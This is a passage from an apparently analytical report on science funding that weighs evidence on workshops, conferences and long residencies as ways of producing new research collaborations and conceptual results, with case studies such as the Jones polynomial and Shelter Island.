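**Talks or working time.** By the Scialog measure, two people who sit through a 75-minute talk in a room of 28 get about five minutes of contact, and even that is an overestimate, since most of the audience says nothing. In two hours in a group of five, they get 48 minutes. This may partly explain why AIM's afternoons work, though nobody has applied the measure there. Some talks are still necessary, because people from different areas need a common vocabulary to work together, but AIM found that more than two a day left too little time for the groups.

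In *A Workshop that Works* (2018), the physicists Yunes and Key draw on their own experience and conversations with other organisers to recommend a different format. They suggest three 90-minute sessions a day, each with one short talk and plenty of interruptions, and leave the joint work to long coffee and lunch breaks. They think two or three days is best, because people tire and have duties at home. AIM's five days may work because participants spend half of each day doing something other than listening. There is no direct comparison of the two formats, but two days leave little time for groups to start work on a problem once everyone has agreed what the problems are.

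**Assigned or free groups.** Scialog assigns people to groups, and AIM lets them choose. Assignment introduces people who would not have picked each other, while free choice lets people work on a problem they care about, which presumably matters more for work that has to continue after they go home. A workshop can do both. For example, it could assign groups of three or four strangers for half an hour on Monday to find a question they could work on together, then use the two-vote method from Tuesday on. Scialog now tells participants beforehand whom they will meet in their small groups, so that they can look each other up.

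If the aim is to start new collaborations, the organisers should invite people who share interests but have not worked together, as AIM does, and keep friends apart in any assigned sessions. If the aim is to finish something, an existing team will be quicker, and a small-group stay such as Oberwolfach's Research Fellows programme suits it better than a workshop. When half the guests are old friends, they tend to form their own group.

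### Common failures

The most common problem is probably too many polished talks. Yunes and Key warn that speakers reuse old talks, and that a formal discussion session easily becomes another talk by the moderator or panel. They ask speakers for 30 to 45 minutes of material in a 90-minute slot, suggest opening with questions instead of answers, and appoint a chair willing to ask the first question. Very large rooms and technical talks that only a few people can follow also kill discussion.

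Other workshops fail by leaving too much to chance. Manes told Pasadena Now (*AIM Workshop Expands Collaborative Research in Arithmetic Dynamics*, 2025) that "You can't just put people in a room together" and hope for the best. But organisers can also plan too much. If they fix every speaker months ahead and the group discovers on Tuesday that it needs one participant's method, there is no slot for that person to present it on Thursday.

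### Moving the workshop online

AIM held 22 virtual workshops between August 2020 and December 2021. Ordinary video calls seemed inadequate, so it used Sococo, which shows a floor plan of meeting rooms that people can move between. Asked whether these workshops were as effective as the ones in person, Donaldson and colleagues answer "Definitely not", but they call it the wrong question for a time when people had no alternative. Participants were distracted at home and lived in different time zones, but groups still began work on new problems and continued afterwards.

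Scialog has more systematic evidence. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) compares five virtual and four in-person Scialogs. Assigned sessions affected who teamed up in both formats, but mattered more online, where people had fewer chances to meet informally. Research Corporation for Science Advancement (2025) reports that the virtual meetings were about half as effective at building a community, and that 80% of their participants submitted a proposal, against 88% in person. The virtual meetings were also a day shorter and took place during a pandemic, so the online format may not fully explain these gaps. Scialog returned to meeting in person in 2022 and decided against fully hybrid meetings because it is hard to keep remote participants on an equal footing.

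Online workshops can still suit a task that people can divide up and do on their own computers. The American Institute of Mathematics' *The View from AIM* (2025) describes one from June 2024, in which more than 30 people translated parts of algebraic geometry into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The workshop ran from nine to five Eastern time, so participants in Taiwan worked through the night. It led to 56 proposed additions to Lean's mathematical library, which one organiser called a huge number.

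AIM also runs online Research Communities, usually of 50 or more people, and describes some of them as workshops "in slow motion". They open with a problem session and form groups by a version of the two-vote method, sometimes over several days. The groups then meet about once a week for a semester or a year. One community, on a problem in graph theory, has run since 2021, and half its members work at colleges that don't offer a doctorate in mathematics. Some of them have heavy teaching loads or young children and could not have travelled to Pasadena for a week.

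## Judging what a single week produces

The staff of the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) believe that their workshops start partnerships that would not otherwise exist. Testing this requires a comparison group of people who missed the meeting by accident or random assignment. The very few studies that have one cover conferences or evening events instead of workshops, but they give an idea of how large an effect to expect.

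### New collaborations

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The full programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin could identify the people who would have met (*Lost in the Storm*, 2018). For comparison they used the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, a similar four-day event held each April. The programmes of both meetings from 2009 to 2012 name 17,467 academics.

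The researchers then looked for papers later co-written by two people on the same programme. To leave out work that was nearly finished, they started counting working papers one year after each meeting and journal articles two to three years after it. They also excluded pairs who had presented a joint paper at the meeting. Their estimate is the change in co-authorship for the New Orleans meeting in 2012 minus the change for the Midwest meeting, which removes anything that affected the whole discipline that year.

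On average, 15.6% of the people on a programme later co-wrote a paper with someone else on the same programme. The cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. By a simpler count, 76 fewer pairs of co-authors formed among the 4,203 people on the programme, or one for every 55 people.

The loss fell on people from different institutions, while colleagues at the same university showed no significant change, presumably because they could talk on campus. People working on the same broad theme lost the most. Their chance of teaming up roughly halved, although the drop was smaller and not significant among those certain to have attended. Appearing in the same session made no detectable difference.

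The meetings seem to have changed whom people wrote with more than how much they wrote. The cancellation had no measurable effect on the number of papers each person published. People may have found other co-authors instead, but the evidence for this could be due to chance. Those substitutes may have been worse matches, because the papers that pairs from the cancelled meeting published together appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average. The storm also cancelled job interviews, which might have affected careers, but Campos and colleagues found no sign that this explains the result.

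*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which chance decided who met whom. Over three evenings in early 2012, 402 researchers came to a symposium on medical imaging, which they had to attend to apply for a $50,000 grant. The organisers randomly assigned each person to an evening and one of four rooms, where people discussed posters of their ideas for two 45-minute sessions. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information.

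Sharing a room made two people 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, reports that the chance rose from 0.16% to 0.28%. If the twelve rooms were equally full, they held about 6,500 pairs of people, so roughly eight extra pairs applied together, or one for every 50 people. This is a large relative effect for an hour and a half among people who already worked for the same university and its hospitals, but joint grant applications are easier to start than papers.

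Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Badges had recorded face-to-face conversations for 306 people, who made up 15,817 pairs who attended on the same evening. Across these pairs, sharing a room was almost uncorrelated with the number of later joint papers. Only some kinds of pair benefited. Those who talked and whose medical specialties partly overlapped wrote an estimated 1.2 more papers together, while those in the same specialty wrote about one fewer.

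The last two figures are hard to trust. The average pair wrote only 0.03 joint papers in six years, and only 1.9% of pairs had partly overlapping specialties. That is about 300 pairs, of whom perhaps 80 shared a room, so a couple of prolific partnerships could account for the whole effect. A result about the spread of ideas is based on more people. When two people with moderately similar research interests talked, each went on to use about six of the other's subject keywords, roughly as many as one paper has. This suggests that a conversation can change what people work on even if they never write together.

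The Gordon Research Conferences are closer to a workshop. Between 80 and 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site, with one session at a time and free afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee to one or two scientists with the same research topics and a similar publication record, because the organisers' privacy rules prevented them from using people who were accepted but did not come. They followed everyone for five years before and after the conference.

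Attendees who had never written with anyone else at the conference increased their joint papers with other attendees by 9.4%, and those who had done so before increased theirs by 19.5%. These percentages apply to the number of joint papers plus one, a common way of handling zeros, so for someone who would otherwise have written none, a 9.4% rise means roughly a tenth of a joint paper a year. As in the hurricane study, total collaboration barely changed, rising by a statistically insignificant 2.1%.

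Matching cannot remove every difference between people who sign up for a conference and people who don't. Chai and Freeman therefore predicted attendance from distance to the venue, length of career and similarity to the typical attendee, and used the prediction in place of actual attendance. This works only if those three things affect collaboration solely through attendance, which is doubtful because people at different career stages collaborate differently anyway. Without the prediction step, the estimated rise for people with no earlier ties was roughly tenfold instead of 9.4%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

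Participants tend to be more positive. Chai and Freeman interviewed 18 life scientists. One had lacked confidence in a theory until a talk on an apparently unrelated subject made it seem worth a few experiments. Another heard about microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, at a railway station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them. Co-authorship studies could miss both benefits, since neither had to lead to a joint paper. But interviews can overstate the benefits, because people who gained nothing have no story to tell.

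### Dagstuhl and the missing effect

Of these studies, only the Dagstuhl study by Staudt and colleagues examined small, invited seminars, the format considered here. It found no lasting rise in collaboration. The researchers had expected one because, in their own experience, the seminars were valuable for networking.

The centre's records covered 11,625 guests, and the publication data ran up to 2009. Matching by name found 72% of the people invited. For each seminar the researchers followed those who came and those who declined, and for comparison they added groups picked at random and groups already linked by joint papers. Three of their yearly measures describe output: papers, joint papers and co-authors per person. The other two describe how closely a group works together:

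- inside share = joint papers with at least two authors from the group ÷ all joint papers by its members
- density = pairs in the group with a joint paper that year ÷ all possible pairs

In a group of three people, for example, two pairs with a joint paper give a density of 2/3.

Attendees scored higher than those who declined on both measures of closeness, but they had also scored higher before the seminar, and both groups' scores drifted down afterwards.

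Staudt and colleagues sensibly looked more closely at seminars meant to launch new areas. They reasoned that an established area usually has its own conference, so they searched for seminars whose guests did not overlap strongly with the participants of any one conference, and picked ten by hand. These guests had indeed written few papers together, and the seminars did not visibly change that.

The positive studies and this one could both be right, for several reasons.

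**Yearly data.** The database records only the year of publication. If a seminar of 40 people produces three new partnerships whose first papers appear in three different years, density rises by only 0.13 percentage points in each of those years. Seminars near the end of the period also had only a year or two of follow-up. But computer scientists publish quickly, and even a spread-out rise should lift attendees above those who declined. The spread of publication dates explains why there was no spike after a seminar, but not why there was no gap between the two groups.

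**Group averages** are a more convincing explanation. The researchers looked for trends in yearly plots of the median and spread across seminars. If one seminar in five started ten partnerships and the rest started none, the average would be two per seminar but the median would be zero. Their measures also count old and new partnerships alike, so a new pair that replaced an old one would leave density unchanged. Campos and colleagues found signs of such replacement, and Chai and Freeman found that overall collaboration hardly changed. The Dagstuhl study did not count first-time pairs separately, which would have shown whether replacement happened there.

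**Earlier acquaintance.** People who already write together have fewer new partners to find among the guests. This fits the finding that those who accepted were a closer group, but guests at the ten launch seminars had worked together much less, which counts against it. Chai and Freeman also found a larger rise among people with earlier ties than among those without. Acquaintance is probably a minor part of the explanation.

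**Too few seminars.** The earlier calculation about breakthroughs can be adapted to count new pairs. Let *m₁* be the average number of new pairs a group would form without a seminar and *m₂* the average with one. If pairs form independently, the count varies from group to group by about the square root of its average. The number of groups of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is then about

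*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*m₁* + *m₂*) / (*m₂* − *m₁*)²

Suppose a group would form six new pairs anyway and the seminar adds one, which is close to the 16% effect in the hurricane study. Then *n* is 7.85 × 13, so a study would need about 102 seminars and as many comparison groups. With ten of each, it could reliably detect only a rise from six pairs to about nine and a half or more. We can therefore learn little from the ten launch seminars about an effect of ordinary size.

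Low statistical power is a weaker explanation for the result from the full dataset, since 11,625 guests would fill about 290 seminars of 40 people. A pooled estimate from that many seminars might have detected one extra partnership per seminar. But the groups of people who declined were often small, and the study excluded some that were too small to use. It also matched people by name, which misses some real partnerships and records some false ones. Most importantly, the researchers judged the trends from plots and did not report an estimated effect with an uncertainty range.

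The plots make it unlikely that Dagstuhl seminars regularly double the joint work within a group, but an extra pair of collaborators or two could easily go unnoticed in them.

### Results that followed a week

New pairs matter to a funder mainly because of what they go on to prove or define. Since 2018, AIM's Alexanderson Award has gone to outstanding papers from the institute's own programmes. American Institute of Mathematics' *Alexanderson Award* lists seven winners up to 2025, four from workshops and three from SQuaREs. In a SQuaRE, a team of four to six people spends a week at AIM and can return for a second and third week in later years. Donaldson and colleagues give the dates for the first five awards, and American Institute of Mathematics gives them for the sixth.

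| Award | Subject of the paper | Format and date | Published | Years from first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | polymers in random media | workshop, October 2011 | 2014 | 3 |
| 2019 | modular categories | workshop, March 2012 | 2016 | 4 |
| 2020 | curves of genus 2 | SQuaRE, 2016–2019 | 2020 | 4 |
| 2022 | unitary Shimura varieties | SQuaRE, 2014–2016 | 2020 | 6 |
| 2023 | multiplicative functions | workshop, December 2018 | 2023 | 5 |
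| 2024 | energy of points on spheres | workshop, 2018 | 2021 | 3 |

The workshop papers appeared three to five years after the meeting. Only two of the six were in print within three years, so a funder reviewing the programme then would have missed most of its best work. Mathematics journals are slow, but authors usually post a preprint first, so an evaluator who looks for preprints can see results sooner. The 2025 award went to a SQuaRE team for papers from 2021 and 2022. The American Institute of Mathematics describes these papers as significant progress on two generalisations of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous problem about elliptic curves.

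Other fields can have similar delays. Lane and colleagues mention the cell biologist William Earnshaw, who happened to hear a talk at a 2013 conference and approached the two speakers afterwards. Their three laboratories published a joint paper in *Science* in 2018.

Seven awards are far too few to show whether workshops or small teams produce better papers. In its first 16 months in Pasadena, AIM hosted 34 workshops of up to 28 people and 148 SQuaREs of about five, which is at most about 950 guest-weeks for workshops and about 740 for SQuaREs. The awards split in close to the same ratio, with four for workshops and three for SQuaREs, but the mix of formats may have been different when the winning teams met.

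It is also unclear how much the meetings contributed. A committee from AIM's scientific board picks the best paper from AIM's own list, so a paper would win even if the workshops added little. Terence Tao had already written papers with each of his four co-authors on the 2023 paper, though the workshop may have given the five their problem or brought them together as a group.

The best-known case of a quick result dates from June 1947, when about two dozen physicists met for three days on Shelter Island, New York. Willis Lamb reported that two energy levels of the hydrogen atom differed slightly, though they were equal according to the accepted theory. Several people suspected that the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field caused the difference, but calculations of that effect gave infinite answers. Hendrik Kramers argued at the meeting that the electron's measured mass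 already includes part of this effect.

Hans Bethe worked out an answer on the train to Schenectady just after the conference. He subtracted the part of the effect that a free electron would also show, ignored contributions at very high energies, and got a difference of about 1,040 megahertz, close to the 1,000 or so that Lamb had measured. He submitted the paper before the end of the month. The calculation showed physicists how to get finite answers from the theory, and Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented much fuller versions at a follow-up meeting in 1948.

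Bethe would probably have done the calculation anyway, since Lamb published his measurement that summer and other theorists had similar ideas about the cause. The Shelter Island meeting may have saved only weeks or months. But it also gave many of the leading theorists the same problem at the same time, and Kramers's suggestion for solving it. The meeting had a surprising new measurement to explain, which a workshop on definitions usually lacks. People also remember it because Bethe succeeded, and nobody keeps a record of the three-day meetings that led to nothing.

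A smaller example from alignment research is a 2012 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The workshop led to a new result on how a logical theory can describe the probabilities it assigns to its own statements.

### Why a list of publications is not a measure

*Dagstuhl's Impact*, a web page where Schloss Dagstuhl lists publications that participants report as consequences of a seminar, has more ordinary examples. One is "Translon", a 2025 article in *Nature Methods* that proposes a single term for translated regions, the stretches of genetic material that cells read to make proteins. It followed a seminar in December 2024. Agreeing on a term is a small conceptual result, and an evaluator can search later abstracts to see whether other biologists adopt it. A seminar in May 2025 led to a research manifesto on using AI agents to manage business processes.

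The list depends on participants telling the library about their work, so a seminar looks unproductive if they forget. Schloss Dagstuhl suggests wordings for acknowledgements that range from work that "has benefitted" from a seminar to work that a seminar initiated, and the list doesn't separate the two. It also sometimes counts the same work more than once. For example, a 2026 paper on memory in learning systems appears both as a preprint and as a conference article.

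Some entries must owe little to the seminar. A 2025 laboratory study of how cells regulate RNA, with 16 authors, is also listed beside the December 2024 meeting. A team that size probably started its experiments well before the seminar, although a discussion there may have improved the paper. There is also no matching list of what people who declined their invitations went on to publish.

The list would be more useful if each entry included a sentence on what happened at the seminar, such as who posed the question and whether the authors had worked together before. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a paper would have been written without the seminar, but they could exclude papers that were already under way.

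### What a week can take credit for

The hurricane study and the Harvard experiment both found about one extra pair for every 50 participants. At the rate estimated earlier for Oberwolfach, about €1,600 per guest per week, each extra pair would cost roughly €80,000. That is probably too pessimistic for a workshop, because five days with 28 guests gives people much more time together than a large conference or a 90-minute poster session.

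Chai and Freeman's estimate is much higher. If attendees who don't yet know each other's work closely each gain a tenth of a joint paper a year, 28 of them would write about seven extra papers together over five years, counting two attendees per paper, at a cost of about €6,400 each. This figure relies on a doubtful method of predicting attendance, and it counts papers instead of pairs, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that an organiser should expect a few extra partnerships from a good workshop and be sceptical of a claim of twenty.

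An organiser can reasonably claim credit for a new partnership if the two people had not written together before, came from different institutions, and started on a problem that someone recorded during the week. The case is weaker for colleagues from the same department, who would probably have met anyway, and for teams that arrived with a project. There is no good evidence that a week increases participants' total number of papers, so organisers shouldn't credit the workshop with a rise in that number.

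When a workshop leads to a durable result, organisers can usually show at most that the problem, the method or the team came together during the week. The proof may take participants another three to five years of work at home, funded by their universities. A week can also produce an idea sooner, as at Shelter Island, and in a fast-moving field a gain of a few months may justify the cost of the meeting. To make that case, organisers need to say who else was working on the problem at the time and how far they had got.

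## Deciding when people need months together

Supporters of long residencies think a week is too short for the most valuable conceptual work. They argue that conceptual work needs uninterrupted time, that people from different fields need weeks to build a shared vocabulary, and that chance meetings between fields need a long overlap in one place. If all of this is true, a funder who wants a new idea linking two fields should fund a residency lasting months.

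Each of these needs can be met more cheaply without a residency, however. A funder can pay a university to release someone from teaching, people can learn vocabulary from a reading list, and strangers can meet at a workshop. A residency therefore makes most sense when a project needs all three at once. Supporters have illustrated this with the Jones polynomial, a 1984 discovery that linked two distant parts of mathematics.

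### How Jones found his polynomial

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Two drawings of the same knot can look very different, so mathematicians use invariants, quantities that are the same for every drawing of a given knot. If two drawings have different values, they show different knots. The Jones polynomial is an invariant written in terms of a variable *t*. It equals 1 for a plain loop and *t* + *t*³ − *t*⁴ for the trefoil, the simplest true knot. The trefoil's mirror image has the same expression with 1/*t* in place of *t*, so the two trefoils are different knots. The Alexander polynomial, the standard invariant before it, can't tell them apart.

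*U.S. Research Institutes in the Mathematical Sciences* (1999), an assessment by a National Research Council committee, credits the discovery of the Jones polynomial to the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) in Berkeley. In the mid-1980s the institute deliberately ran two programmes at the same time, one on operator algebras, Vaughan Jones's subject, and one on low-dimensional topology, which includes the study of knots. According to the committee, talking to the topologists led Jones to notice that some of his equations resembled those of the braid group, and he then discovered the polynomial.

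The dates don't fit this account. Jones went to MSRI for the academic year 1984–85, and he already had the polynomial in May 1984. Birman (2022), in *Algebra, Topology and the discoveries of Vaughan Jones*, worked out the order of events partly from her own diary. Joan Birman is the topologist who helped him. Together with the recollections that Bisch, Evans and colleagues, in *Memories of Vaughan Jones* (2021), collected from his friends, her account gives this sequence:

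- **1982.** Jones visited Los Angeles for a week in the spring, and the algebraist Robert Steinberg pointed out that his equations resembled some that algebraists already knew. By the summer Jones had realised that they also described braids, which are sets of strands that cross over and under each other.
- **1983.** He gave a talk about this in Kyoto and asked mathematicians in several places why braids had turned up in his work. Nobody could tell him.
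- **Early spring 1984.** He went to a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study and mentioned the puzzle at tea to Caroline Series, who was a member there. She suggested that he consult Birman, the author of a book on braids.
- **14 May.** Birman met him at Columbia University and explained why a theorem by Andrei Markov mattered. Joining the top ends of a braid to the bottom ends makes a knot or a set of linked loops. Markov's theorem gives two kinds of move that connect any two braids that make the same knot.
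- **The following week.** Jones already had a way of attaching a quantity to each braid, and one kind of move left it unchanged. He found that he could rescale it so that the other kind left it unchanged too. The result then depended only on the knot.
- **22 May.** He brought Birman the polynomial without knowing whether it was new. She had a file of braids whose knots the Alexander polynomial could not distinguish from plain loops. The new polynomial could, so the two invariants were different.

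The MSRI year came afterwards. Masamichi Takesaki, who sat on its programme committee, recalls that the organisers paired the two subjects to cover as much of mathematics as possible, and that the link between them was a surprise. Helping each side learn about the other's work then became a major focus of the year. Birman and Jones met again at a week-long conference there in October, and Jones continued their discussions in letters that November, which the online archive Celebratio Mathematica has published. But five groups independently found a more general polynomial, so other mathematicians would probably have developed the idea quickly without the programme.

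Jones took nearly two years to get from braids to knots while working in an ordinary university post. The help he needed from others came in short conversations. A residency played a small part, since Series's stay at the Institute for Advanced Study brought her to tea.

### What the 1999 assessment rests on

The National Research Council's committee wrote that year-long programmes often stimulate a field for years afterwards and that new areas of research have emerged from them. Besides the knot theory example, it described the 1995–96 year on materials science at the Institute for Mathematics and its Applications in Minneapolis. Work there on alloys that change shape in a magnetic field led to new materials in which this effect was about 50 times as large as in the previous record holders. The committee also credited the institute with helping the mathematical community in this area grow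 more than fivefold in ten years.

The committee drew on its members' experience and on replies to a public call for comments. It did not compare these fields with similar ones that had no special year. Its mistake about Jones shows how easily people credit a famous result to the programme where they heard about it. The materials example is more convincing because the committee traces the work from a 1984–85 programme through the 1995–96 year to the alloys, though some of that growth may have happened anyway.

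Some of the replies support long stays. A visitor who spent a semester at MSRI wrote that a good conference would not have been as stimulating, and that "I needed the continuing contact over a period of time" to understand the issues. The main organiser of a year in Minneapolis said that the participants wrote many joint papers that would not otherwise exist. But another person described a "tremendous impact" from about 25 days at MSRI, spread over three visits and including two weeks of workshops. Like other participants' stories, these replies can't show how often either kind of visit works.

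### Uninterrupted time

The best evidence on giving researchers time comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit, supports scientists for five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects freely. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, usually last three to five years and pay for a specific project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly depended on the NIH.

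The Howard Hughes scientists were already doing better than the prizewinners before their appointment. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each person's chance of being appointed from their earlier highly cited papers, funding and other characteristics. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees, then compared how much each group's output had changed. Leaving out people with no close match reduced the groups to 69 appointees and 348 prizewinners.

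Appointment raised the number of papers by about 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 97%. Appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks. Appointees only began to diverge from the comparison group four or five years after their appointments.

The selection panel may have recognised people who were about to take risks anyway, and Howard Hughes also gave them generous budgets. More importantly for residencies, the scientists stayed at their own universities, so the study is evidence for long commitments and tolerance of failure but not for bringing people together. A one-year residency may not give people the same freedom, especially if they have to spend the autumn applying for their next job. A funder who wants people to try ideas that could fail might do better to pay one person at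 their own university for five years than five people at an institute for one year.

### A shared vocabulary

Birman and Jones did not need weeks to begin working together, although Birman describes algebra and topology as two subjects "each with its own language, but initially without a dictionary". Jones had read about braids and had cited her book, so they had one topic in common. Birman did not know his branch of algebra, which he explained to her in a letter on 31 May, after the discovery.

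This is only one case, and Jones had unknowingly prepared for the meeting by working on braids for almost two years. Where neither side knows any of the other's concepts, a week of talks may only show people what they need to read. Nobody seems to have measured how long people take to learn each other's concepts. Organisers can estimate this roughly by asking a few people from each side to read the same introductory paper and discuss it by video call. If they can agree on a question after two or three calls, they probably don't need a semester to learn each other's terms.

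### Chance meetings

Chance meetings are the weakest reason for choosing a long stay over a workshop. One way to see this is to count pair-weeks, where a pair-week is two people spending one week in the same place. If *N* people stay for the same *w* weeks, they have *w* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pair-weeks. The table shows what a funder gets from 50 person-weeks, the equivalent of one workshop.

| People | Weeks each | Pairs | Pair-weeks |
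|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 225 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The workshop gives people far more chances to meet someone useful. Longer stays do better only if pairs need a lot of time together before they get results, as in the threshold model of the Scialog conferences. If two people from distant fields need a month before their conversations become useful, the workshop produces no pairs that reach that point, and the group of ten produces up to 45.

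The calculation changes if the institute is already busy. One visitor who stays for 50 weeks among 40 other people adds 2,000 pair-weeks, though somebody else is paying for those 40 people. This is a good reason to send a single resident to a busy institute or a special programme rather than a quiet institute.

Being near other people does not guarantee collaboration. *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT through spatial organization* found inconclusive results on whether campus layout affected academic output. The building that houses MIT's cancer research centre had the highest share of papers written jointly by MIT staff. But the centre also had a $100 million gift, money for joint projects and a mission to bring fields together, so sharing a building may not explain much of this.

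### Are famous institutes evidence for long stays?

Residential institutes have excellent publication records, but their visitors would probably do well elsewhere. In *Productivity and mobility in academic research* (2013), Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker studied 32,574 mathematicians who published at least two papers in 98 leading journals between 1984 and 2006. They scored each paper by its length times the square of its journal's citation rate, and divided the score equally among its authors. Two institutes with few teaching duties, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris and the Institute for Advanced Study, ranked first and second in average score per person.

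To find out whether places like these make people more productive, the researchers used this model:

yearly score = person + department + field + year + other factors

The "person" term stands for whatever is constant about a mathematician, such as talent. Many people changed departments, so the researchers could compare the same person's work in different places. Most of the apparent advantage of strong departments then disappeared, because those departments mainly succeed by hiring promising people. The remaining department effects were generally small and had little to do with the department's quality.

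Some of the other results are more encouraging for residencies. People tended to produce more after each move, even after the researchers accounted for differences between people, and having co-authors from another specialty was also associated with higher output. But the researchers identified moves from the addresses on papers, so many of the moves were new jobs rather than visits. People may also move because their work is going well. The researchers think sudden changes in someone's work rarely cause a move, but they can't rule it out.

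The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, which runs programmes lasting weeks or months, has an even more impressive score. In *National scientific facilities and their science impact on nonbiomedical research*, Kinney (2007) used the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. Because this measure favours large institutions, she divided it by the number of papers raised to the power 0.4. The institute, with 972 papers and an h-index of 103, scored 6.56, compared with 6.30 for Berkeley's astronomy department and 6.15 for Harvard across the physical sciences and engineering.

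KITP promotes this on its website, where it describes itself as the highest ranked of all research facilities. Kinney notes that many of the papers' authors were visitors with posts elsewhere, and that it isn't appropriate to compare an institute for one discipline with institutions that cover many. Physics papers also attract more citations than mathematics or engineering papers. The score mainly shows that very good physicists visit KITP and mention it on good papers.

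### When constant contact hurts

People who need months on a problem may not benefit from spending all of that time together. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with groups of three. Each person saw a map of 25 cities and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to look for the shortest round trip through all of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the other two members' latest routes in every round, in every third round, or never.

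| Could see others' routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Constant contact led people to copy each other and stop exploring. People who never saw anyone else's route explored the most, but their average route was worse. Groups with occasional contact had average routes as good as those of groups in constant contact, and they found the shortest route about as often as people working alone (48.3% versus 44.1%, a difference that could easily be chance). Even the person with the best route improved most in the rounds with contact, because the others' worse routes contained good sections that the best one lacked.

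The advantage disappeared when the computer saved each person's best route and let them reload it. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials, because people kept returning to their saved routes. Researchers keep notes and drafts, so they may have the same problem even when they work alone. The task was also much simpler than research. It lasted about 15 minutes and gave people an exact score for every attempt, which researchers don't get when they propose a definition.

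The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Each researcher starts with a different estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, and tries it only if that estimate is above one half. Only C and D start above one half, so they try it, while A and B stay with the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one.

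Suppose that C and D both get disappointing results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66, which is odds of 1.94. The odds fall to 1.29 after one result, a probability of 0.56, and to 0.86 after two, a probability of 0.46.

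| Researcher | At the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone shares their results, all four drop below one half. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D knows only her own result, she carries on, and one good result would take her back to 0.66. If she relied only on her own trials from then on, she would have a one in three chance of never giving up, compared with no chance when everyone shares their results.

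Zollman also ran 10,000 computer simulations for each of several larger communities. Communities where each person saw only two neighbours' results reached the right answer more often than communities where everyone saw everything, but they took much longer. Funders therefore face a trade-off between speed and reliability.

The result depends on the evidence being weak. If a disappointing result had a probability of 0.2 under the better treatment and 0.8 under the worse one, D's confidence would fall to 0.33 after her own result alone, and she would give up anyway. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that less contact helps only in some of the model's settings. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence*, found that the effect of a communication network also depends on the question people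 are trying to answer.

Early conceptual work probably resembles the case with weak evidence, because a good definition can fail in its first two applications for reasons unrelated to its merits. A residency that puts everyone in one seminar could therefore abandon the better idea within a month. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting two small groups develop rival definitions separately and compare them every few weeks. They should also leave some days unscheduled. There is less reason to separate people when they can check their work quickly, as with a proof or a calculation.

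### Signs that a problem needs months

A long stay is probably worth the money when several of these are true:

- People from the two fields have already met for a week, and spent most of it explaining their terms.
- Someone has a clear puzzle but doesn't know which field could solve it, as Jones did in 1983. It helps to go somewhere with many long-term visitors from other fields.
- The group has to agree on a whole system of definitions, as at the Institute for Advanced Study's special year on univalent foundations, a new basis for mathematics.
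- The first few attempts are likely to fail, and the participants' jobs at home leave no time for failed attempts.
- The participants have secure posts or funding for the following years, so they can continue the work after they leave.

A week, a short visit or time at home will probably be enough in other cases:

- The organisers can name the person who is likely to have the missing piece. Paying for a train ticket is much cheaper than a residency.
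- The participants already share a vocabulary, and the problem divides into parts that they can do separately.
- The main aim is for people to meet.
- One person needs time to think and has no particular need of company.
- Nobody can say what the participants would do in the second month that they couldn't do at home.

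## Linking short meetings to longer stays

Organisers can see few of these signs before people have met. They usually have to hold a workshop to find out that two fields need a week just to explain their terms, or that nobody in the room can solve the puzzle. A funder can therefore pay for the short meeting first and decide afterwards who should get more time. Some well-known results came from a sequence like this, though nobody planned the whole sequence.

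### Homotopy type theory

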